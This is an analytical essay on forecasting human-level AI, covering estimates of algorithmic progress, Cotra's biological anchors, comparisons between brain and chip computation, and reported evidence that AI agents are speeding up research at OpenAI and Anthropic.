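Even when researchers know the size of an improvement, they may not know what caused it. Patel argues that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, including expert examples for each skill. His evidence is that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can train on a leading model's answers but can't easily copy its developers' settings and tricks, so he infers that data matters more. This inference is weak because if a company invented a much better training method, its model's answers would improve, and rivals could train on those answers without learning the method.

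Patel's experiment with Han gives more direct evidence. Newer text produced a gain of 12.0, and newer recipes produced a gain of 3.7. But they acknowledge in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that the result depends on the test. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes research papers, computer code and patents, gave much worse results than training on an older set of ordinary web pages. They think this is because their test consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in plain English. A programming test might have ranked the two collections differently.

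Byrnes estimates that, apart from the well-tuned transformer itself, better learning algorithms brought less than a tenfold gain between 2018 and early 2026. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data)

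The breakdown is plausible, but it doesn't confirm his view. The hardware figure comes from a measured trend, while the others are guesses that multiply to the right total.

Byrnes also argues that speedups from better code can't continue forever. One of his readers collected figures showing that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed since 2019. A company at 40% could speed up its training by at most a factor of 2.5 this way. Companies may also count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their theoretical speed it can use drops from 60% to 40%, then its engineers raise it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, although it only lets the company use the extra chips as well as it used the old ones.

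The same reader thought Byrnes was underestimating algorithms and listed more than a dozen recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of them, the optimiser Muon, may give a twofold gain. The reader also noted that two families of open models from 2023 matched the score of DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher on a test of common sense, using about a tenth of the computing power. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody could settle the matter, because Gopher differed from the other models in both data and method.

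Another reader questioned the distinction between data and algorithms. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so its algorithm produced its data. Mathematics problems with checkable answers became far more valuable once developers knew how to use them in reinforcement learning. Data also affects how well algorithms work. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because language models had become good enough to solve some problems before that training began.

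The estimates disagree partly because they use different measures. Byrnes notes that better training data helps only slightly with predicting a fixed collection of text but probably helps a lot on benchmarks. The transformer can therefore account for most of the improvement in estimates based on text prediction, while better data accounts for most of it in Patel and Han's results. Neither finding shows that models now need fewer examples to learn a new skill, and Patel doubts that there has been much progress on this.

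### Converting effective compute into better workers

Forecasters sometimes want to know what a gain in effective compute would mean in practice. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from an AI safety organisation, offers a conversion for the period after AI matches top human researchers. It estimates that each tenfold gain from better software could provide all of the following together:

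- three times as many copies of the AI
- 1.25 times the speed
- a rank 20 times higher among human professionals, such as a move from 1,000th best to 50th best

The essay's author prefers to replace the rank with an improvement in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold gain. A person one standard deviation above the median does better than 84% of people in the profession, and a person two above does better than 98%. A millionfold gain is six tenfold gains, so it would give 3⁶ = 729 times as many copies, 1.25⁶ = 3.8 times the speed and an improvement in quality of 7.2 standard deviations. An AI that started slightly below the best people would end up about six standard deviations above them.

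The estimate of quality draws on four comparisons:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on mathematics and programming contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during its training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

The exams are reasonable evidence for a narrow claim. The five leads Redwood Research lists for GPT-4 range from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on a calculus exam, and average 1.2. GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times more effective compute, so the gain per tenfold increase was about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. The brain comparison is much weaker evidence, because it extends a modest correlation among living people to brains ten times as large. One standard deviation in brain size is about 12%, so a tenfold difference is about 20 standard deviations. Each of those goes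 with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ, which gives a total of about six standard deviations of IQ.

The conversion also combines benefits that the evidence doesn't show occurring together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but it cost about 20 times as much per token when it came out. If better software makes the same training budget ten times as effective, a company could train a better model of the same size, but the number of copies it could run would stay the same unless running the model also became more efficient.

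Exam scores mean less for AI than for people. A person who does very well on a law school entrance exam can usually also learn a new job, but GPT-4 could not retain anything from a day's work. Expressing every improvement as an equivalent increase in computing power doesn't show whether a millionfold gain would include continual learning.

For exam-like tests, one standard deviation per tenfold gain is therefore a fair rule of thumb over one or two such gains. The figures for six gains are speculation, and Redwood Research describes the error bars as huge. It also suggests measuring how long AI takes to progress from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, then extending that rate. If that took two years, another five years at the same pace would add 2.5 times as much improvement. This method would use direct observations of research ability, but forecasters can't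 apply it until AI has reached the level of those top researchers.

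## Estimates of the gap between current algorithms and the brain

People who want a single number for how far algorithms have to improve usually compare AI with the brain:

efficiency gap = computation current methods would need to match a person ÷ computation a brain does while growing up

Nobody knows the first quantity, because no AI system can yet do everything a person can. The second depends on the brain's speed, and estimates of that speed differ by factors of thousands. Forecasters guess at both using biological anchors, quantities from biology such as the size of the genome or the computation a brain does in a lifetime.

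### Cotra's six anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could afford that much. Her central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, as Scott Alexander acknowledges in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but forecasters still use her anchors. The table is based on Epoch AI's summary of these anchors.

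| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, on tasks that take minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
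| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, on tasks that take days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, with nervous systems that computed about as fast as a nematode worm's on average. The anchor's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP, spread over 600 million to a billion years, comes to a few thousand FLOP/s per animal. That total is the computation needed to repeat evolution's whole search, so engineers with a better way to search, such as gradient descent, would probably need far less.

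The lifetime anchor is at the other extreme. Cotra thought the raw figure was too low, because the things people build are often less efficient than their counterparts in nature. It would also have meant that a program like AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*, had a substantial chance of transforming the world. Epoch AI gives the raw figure as about 10²⁷ FLOP. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds gives a thousandth of that, and Epoch AI's summary doesn't explain the difference.

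The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight between them. They use the brain's speed but not the length of a childhood. Cotra instead estimated how much training an artificial network of that size would need:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × data points

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text. The horizon is the number of subjective seconds per data point, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Holden Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra assumed a model ten times the size of a brain, in case artificial networks are less well designed than brains.

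Suppose such a model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and needs 10¹⁴ data points. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, training takes 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the same as Cotra's medium-horizon median. A horizon of 30 seconds gives 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, and one of 30 million seconds, or about a year, gives 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP. These are within a factor of about three of her short- and long-horizon medians.

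The horizon is the largest source of uncertainty in the report. Karnofsky gives the example of a model learning to write essays, which could practise on whole essays or practise writing the next sentence and repeat that until the essay was finished. Some technical reviewers thought the most important tasks would break down this way and that Cotra's horizons were too long. LLMs have since learned to work for hours at a time after training mostly on predicting the next token. This supports the reviewers, though reinforcement learning on longer tasks also helped.

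The genome anchor combines a long horizon with far fewer parameters, about 750 million. It treats training as a search for something like a genome, a compact set of instructions that can then learn. Cotra raised the estimate because current networks aren't much like genomes.

The neural network anchors estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. Dividing their medians by 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime implies that those algorithms were between 10⁸ and 10¹³ times less efficient than a brain.

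Algorithms have improved since then. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, a run of that size with today's methods is equivalent to 3⁶ × 5 × 10²⁶, or about 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with 2020 methods. This is well above the lifetime anchor but nearly 300 times below the short-horizon one. At ten times a year, Anson Ho's guess for all kinds of training, the equivalent is 5 × 10³² FLOP, which is above the short-horizon anchor too. AI has not yet had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low for 2020's algorithms. The rate of algorithmic progress is too uncertain to say the same of the short-horizon anchor yet.

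### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. The table multiplies this by three computing speeds for the brain, taken from the range Carlsmith derived from synapses and firing rates, and compares the results with the Grok 4 run.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Computation in a billion seconds (FLOP) | Largest known training run, as a multiple of this |
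|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |

The apparent gap varies by four orders of magnitude, entirely because of uncertainty about the brain, and could even reverse. Carlsmith thought 10²¹ FLOP/s was unlikely to be necessary to match the brain, but did not rule it out. At that speed, a lifetime of brain computation comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times as much as the training run used.

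The largest known training run is an uncertain basis for comparison. Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, and an undisclosed run ten times larger would multiply every entry in the last column by ten. The largest run also doesn't necessarily produce the best model, because training in reasoning can sometimes replace a bigger pre-training run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains.

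A deeper problem is that the ratio measures efficiency only if the model and the person can do the same things. If a company repeats its largest training run with ten times as many chips and the same algorithm, the ratio rises tenfold even though the algorithm is no worse.

Current models know far more than any one person. At the middle speed in the table, the training run used as much computation as 500 human lifetimes. If the model could replace 500 specialists, from tax lawyers to translators of Finnish, there would be no gap, because 500 brains would have needed as much computation to learn the same things. But the model still can't spend six months learning a job and keep what it has learned. If present methods could never supply that ability, the gap would be infinite. The table can't be used to tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

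A fairer comparison would use one ability that both systems have. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physics of brains and computers, compared them on language in a discussion of Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimated that the brain's language areas use 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP in a lifetime of learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 30 to 300 times as much, and learned from nearly a thousand times as much text.

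Cannell and Byrnes found no such gap in the computation needed to use language after learning it. Byrnes estimated that the brain's language areas perform about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time it takes to have a thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses a tenth of that for one step, while Cannell thought the two used about the same amount. GPT-3 was much worse than an educated adult at reasoning in words, so even this comparison is between unequal systems, but it suggests that the brain's advantage is in learning rather than in thinking.

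### One graphics card or a thousand

Byrnes's own estimate is among the lowest. He gave a 75% chance that a gaming computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that researchers already knew the right algorithm and had spent a few years making it efficient.

Byrnes began with Carlsmith's method but chose values near the low end, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second and one FLOP per arrival. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly more than the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. He thinks the true requirement could be about 100 times lower still, because a program can do a neuron's job without simulating the neuron. His analogy is emulating the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it perfectly took a computer running 1,000 times faster, but programs that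 were good enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz computers. The analogy makes a large reduction plausible, but Byrnes doesn't derive the factor of 100.

Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of knowledge. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes, but he kept his 75% because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

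Byrnes extends the argument to training. A person takes about 20 years to grow up and become an engineer, so training a human brain takes about 20 times as much computation as the brain then does in a year of work. Karnofsky had suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for this difference of about seven orders of magnitude. If the human ratio applied to a brain-like AI, people could train one on ordinary gaming hardware.

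At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, however, a billion seconds of learning comes to 10²³ FLOP, which would take one card about 38 years. If the requirement were 100 times lower, it would take less than five months. Using more cards could shorten the time. In a discussion of *brain inspired agi and the lifetime anchor*, a reader noted that AlphaZero trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at the same time. This works for chess games, but a child has to learn arithmetic before algebra, and a thousand copies would have to learn them in the same order.

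Other people put the requirement about 1,000 times higher. Cannell accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes per second, but points out that graphics cards are fast only at multiplying complete tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a table of their connections is mostly zeros, which the card also has to process. Cannell counts 10¹⁵ entries, updated 100 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The researcher davidad reached the same total by allowing 1,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. Both estimates are for running an AI, but using either one would raise the estimate of a lifetime's computation by the same factor.

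For training, Cannell's objection is mainly about memory bandwidth. A card can perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second. If every operation needs a new byte, the card is idle 99% of the time. Cannell concludes that training would take about 1,000 cards instead of one.

Byrnes replies that a program doesn't need a virtual neuron for every real one. For example, if the brain represents an idea by a scattered group of active cells, a program could give the idea a serial number. This might work, but nobody can check without knowing what the cells compute. Byrnes's own greatest doubt is that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation, and compensate with larger computers.

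Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, start from a much higher estimate of the brain's computation, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is close to the compute needed to simulate every neuron with the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues. They think AI could need less than the brain, because engineers are free of many of biology's restrictions, or more, because the first working version of a technology is usually inefficient. They give an 80% chance that it will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. This range includes Cannell's figure but not Byrnes's. Even if the necessary algorithms are found, they give only a 16% chance that such an AI will cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043.

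The table converts these speeds into a lifetime's computation in the same way as before.

| Source | Speed (FLOP/s) | Lifetime (FLOP) | Compared with the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | At most 10¹⁴ | At most 10²³ | At least 5,000 times smaller |
| Cannell and davidad | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times smaller |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 200 to 2,000 times larger |

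If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about how fast the brain computes, current algorithms may already use computation more efficiently than brains do, and AI may fall short of people only because it has had too little computation. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. Theirs would be right only if most of the complicated physics inside each neuron does useful computation.

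### Gains beyond the brain's level

Algorithms could also become more efficient than the brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10¹² before reaching physical limits.

Forethought estimates that algorithms could improve by nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, with twelve in the middle. About five of the twelve would bring algorithms up to the brain's level. Forethought gets the five by comparing a human lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10²⁴ FLOP, with an imagined GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP. The GPT-6 figure assumes that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain's level.

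The first part of Forethought's estimate assumes a training run 200 times larger than any known one. Using Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead shrinks the gap to the brain from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and lowers the middle of the total range from 12 orders of magnitude to about 10. Forethought also assumes that each computation in the model is about as useful as one in a brain, which it acknowledges is a rough guess.

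Forethought expects gains beyond the brain for several reasons. One is that people learn for too short a time to make full use of their brains. According to an argument that Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, scaling laws like Chinchilla's imply that a network the size of a brain should train for millions of years. Early humans could not wait that long, so they evolved large brains that learn quickly. A smaller network that trained for longer might reach the same ability with less computation. Byrnes thinks this is probably only a small part of the explanation, because laws that describe transformers may not apply to the cortex.

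People also spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new. Brains have to work within biological limits, and people have to share what they know through language, which is slow. Finally, some people are far more capable than others whose brains are about the same size, which suggests that evolution has not found the best design.

One reader doubted that better teaching could save so much. Children spend at least a tenth of their first decade learning how the world works, and evolution has probably made the earliest part of this learning efficient. If that tenth can't be shortened, teaching everything else instantly would speed up the decade by a factor of ten at most. The rest of Forethought's gains would have to come from better learning algorithms.

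The larger totals are hard to believe if they mean reaching the same capability with less computation. Starting from 10²⁹ FLOP, a gain of nine orders of magnitude would let Byrnes's graphics card train a human-level AI in two weeks. With a gain of twelve, training would take 20 minutes and use less computation than AlexNet needed in 2012 to learn to label photographs, and with fifteen it would take about a second. The estimate makes more sense for very large training runs, where better algorithms might produce an AI far more capable than a person, rather than a human-level one with less computation. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

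Cannell sees much less room for improvement, because he thinks the brain is already close to the physical limits on energy efficiency. He believes that anyone who fully understood the brain could train a network of the same size on about 1,000 graphics cards. His readers objected that energy efficiency is different from algorithmic efficiency. An airliner uses more energy per mile than a bird but can still be more useful. Byrnes adds that electricity is cheap. A chip that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour.

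Yudkowsky thinks the brain is very far from the best possible algorithm. Byrnes quotes him saying he wouldn't be surprised if human-level AI could eventually run on a home computer from 1995. One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that neurons are slow. Most can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises something, and it has to do a great deal in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in a row, which lets it do some calculations with far fewer operations. For example, a program can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by halving the list 20 times. With time for only one step, it would have to check all million names at once. Nobody knows how much of human thought could be shortened this way.

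In a discussion of *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, another reader expected software to improve by only one to three orders of magnitude before further progress required slow and expensive hardware changes. This does not directly contradict Forethought, because the reader's estimate was for the first 6 to 12 months of rapid improvement, while Forethought's was for the ultimate limit.

### Does the brain's computation matter?

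In 2021 Yudkowsky objected to all estimates of this kind. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is very weak evidence of how much a different algorithm needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thought brains and AI probably use computation just as differently, but that people know too little about either to notice.

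Past forecasts give this objection some support. Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ calculations a second. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow. Some of Moravec's readers reply that he predicted when the hardware would exist and expected the software to take longer. But they thereby concede Yudkowsky's main point, that the date of human-level AI depends on knowledge as much as on hardware.

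Yudkowsky also doubts that a steady rate of improvement can describe how algorithms change from one period to another. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, which implies a reduction by a factor of about 50 over the 15 years to 2021. But researchers with the methods of 2006 could not have matched a 2021 language model with 50 times as much computing power, because they had trouble training networks with even a dozen layers. Similarly, a better algorithm might work differently from today's training, rather than doing the same thing with less computation.

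Cotra and Karnofsky reply that Cotra's estimates can still serve as a rough upper bound. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, then by the time a company can afford to do it, someone will have built human-level AI that way or more cheaply. New discoveries can only lower the cost, so being unable to predict them doesn't undermine the bound. This is a good answer to most of Yudkowsky's argument, but it leaves the size of the gap unknown, since an upper bound of 10³⁴ FLOP is compatible with a true requirement of 10²⁴.

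The bound also fails if brute-force scaling doesn't work. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Transformers have since gone much further, which is evidence against his view. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also changed the training methods, most importantly by adding reinforcement learning, and nobody has trained a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

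The brain provides a more secure upper bound, since its existence shows that some algorithm can reach human ability with a brain's worth of computation, whatever that amount turns out to be. Byrnes says everyone agrees on this. But nobody knows how to write the brain's algorithm, whereas engineers could start on Cotra's brute-force method as soon as they had powerful enough computers.

They would also need tasks for the network to practise on. Karnofsky points out that an AI learning by trial and error needs a huge number of attempts at the hardest tasks, and that arranging these may be prohibitively difficult. Computers are enough for a million attempts at proving theorems, but a million attempts at a year-long laboratory project would take a million laboratory-years, however many chips the company owns.

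## How quickly the gap might close

Cotra's forecast is now old enough to check. She had to guess both how fast effective compute would grow and how much of it human-level AI would need. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of her model that also let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later compared the growth rates in these models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, and Scott Alexander reviews the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The models had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

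Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in Cotra's forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale. She assumed that better algorithms would multiply effective compute by 1.3 a year, but the true figure was about 3.0. The rest of her forecast implies that she expected computing power to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year, fairly close to the actual 3.6.

Alexander describes the distance from 2020's models to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed to cover it is:

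years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Assumption | Computing power × algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.8 × 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only computing power corrected | 3.6 × 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 × 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 × 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the gap would close in 2042 at Cotra's rates and in 2032 at the corrected ones. Her median was later than 2042, so the formula doesn't reproduce her forecast, but it shows how much one wrong rate can change the result. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put the corrected rates into it.

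Cotra based her rate mainly on the study of networks that matched AlexNet, which implied a factor of about 1.7 a year. She then lowered it because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at general ability, and because human-level AI might need progress on several separate problems. The reduction accounts for about a third of her error in estimating algorithmic progress. The rest came from using an image benchmark that was already easy by 2020, while language models had more room to improve.

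She had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to this weakness, and Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that she used single values for rates that were uncertain and could change. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

The size of the gap has a fairly small effect on the date. At 10.7-fold growth per year, a tenfold error in the estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs moves the date by about a year. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a million would therefore disagree about the date by only about six years, as long as present methods can get there at all and growth continues at the same rate.

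### Will the past rate continue?

Computing power may have grown faster than Crox's figure. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, the twelve years would shrink to ten. But that growth is very expensive. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3-fold from 2023 to 2025. That is still very fast, and newer chips do more computation per watt, so the forecast is only a mild sign of a slowdown.

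A larger slowdown in computing growth would also slow algorithmic progress, if much of the measured progress comes from methods that help more at larger computing budgets. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms still improved 3-fold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 25 years. At Forethought's rate for a fixed computing budget, about 1.9-fold a year, it would take 43 years.

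Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

### Discoveries that do not arrive steadily

A growth rate is little help if human-level AI needs a discovery that nobody has made. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he made the case for earlier dates than Cotra's. He argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, someone would find a better approach first. Alexander thinks deep learning has been succeeding quickly so far, with no change of method large enough to invalidate the measurements.

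For people who think a new method is necessary, Alexander offers a rough estimate of the wait in Astral Codex Ten. It uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last comparable advance came *t* years ago, the chance that the next will come within *s* years is:

chance = s ÷ (t + s)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point between the last advance and the next. Suppose the last advance was nine years ago. The next will come within three years only if the whole wait is twelve years or less, which would put the present in the last quarter of the wait. Under the assumption, the chance of that is 25%.

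The transformer appeared nine years ago, so Alexander gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. He argues that even someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should not be confident that human-level AI is decades away.

The result depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. The table applies the formula to four items from Alexander's own list of landmarks.

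| Last comparable advance | Years since then | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 5% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% |
| Reasoning before answering, 2024 | 2 | 60% |

The gap should close soon if AI needs only another improvement like written reasoning, but it should take a long time if AI needs a change as basic as multi-layer networks. The formula doesn't show which of these AI needs.

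The formula can't really be tested against history either. Someone who had used it every year from 1967 to 2010 to name the period with a 25% chance of containing the next advance would have been right only from about 1999 on, the last quarter of the wait. The same would be true of a wait of any length. The formula is right a quarter of the time by construction, but it can't show whether 2026 is early or late in the present wait.

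Lindy's law also counts years instead of research effort. If effort has doubled every three years since 2017, and the first three years count as one unit, the nine years so far contain 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units and the next three will contain 8. Applying the law to effort gives a chance of 8 ÷ (7 + 8), or 53%, of an advance in the next three years. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers, and AI's own contributions, to make the wait shorter than Lindy's law implies. The usual objection is that researchers find the easy ideas first. He replies that in most fields the growing number of researchers has roughly offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, and that AI research is growing unusually fast.

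That reply doesn't fit well with another part of his argument. He says companies won't risk pursuing new approaches while LLMs keep improving. If so, most of the extra researchers are refining LLMs, and total effort overstates the effort going into finding a replacement. The next big advance may also not be the one human-level AI needs. If there is an even chance that it would solve continual learning, for example, the 25% falls to about 12%.

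A new method also has to be scaled up. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that most of this time went into building larger systems, and that companies could now give a promising method enormous computing power immediately. This argument is convincing for a method that runs well on existing chips, but a method that has to learn things in a fixed order might take longer no matter how many chips a company has.

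### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI agents already do a good deal of the routine work in AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The results varied widely by type of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the categories overlap.

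| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Part of the improvement since March may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over, as OpenAI warned. If researchers learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

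Higher success on tasks doesn't translate directly into faster progress. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration*, says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, along with computing power. So far its results show only a small acceleration. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's index of model ability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's index since late 2024, though the two indexes use different tests.

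Estimates of how much AI has raised productivity at Anthropic range from less than twofold to twelvefold. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code implies more than twice as much output per researcher if the code is as good and as concise as before, but notes that others at METR disagree. Some Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this very unlikely if it means that AI helps as much as making everyone work four times as fast. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster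 but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026).

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment in November. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

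The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's research as a whole could still be only about twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of all research work by a factor of 12 and leaves the other half unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 50 + 50/12, or about 54 days, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days.

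At the old rate of 10.7-fold a year, growth would have covered about six of Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude by the end of 2026. The other six would take about six more years at that rate, or about three if progress stays at 1.9 times that rate.

There are several reasons not to rely on this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. But the figure could also be too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times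 in 2026, so some well-informed forecasters have underestimated progress, as Cotra did.

### Known work and new methods

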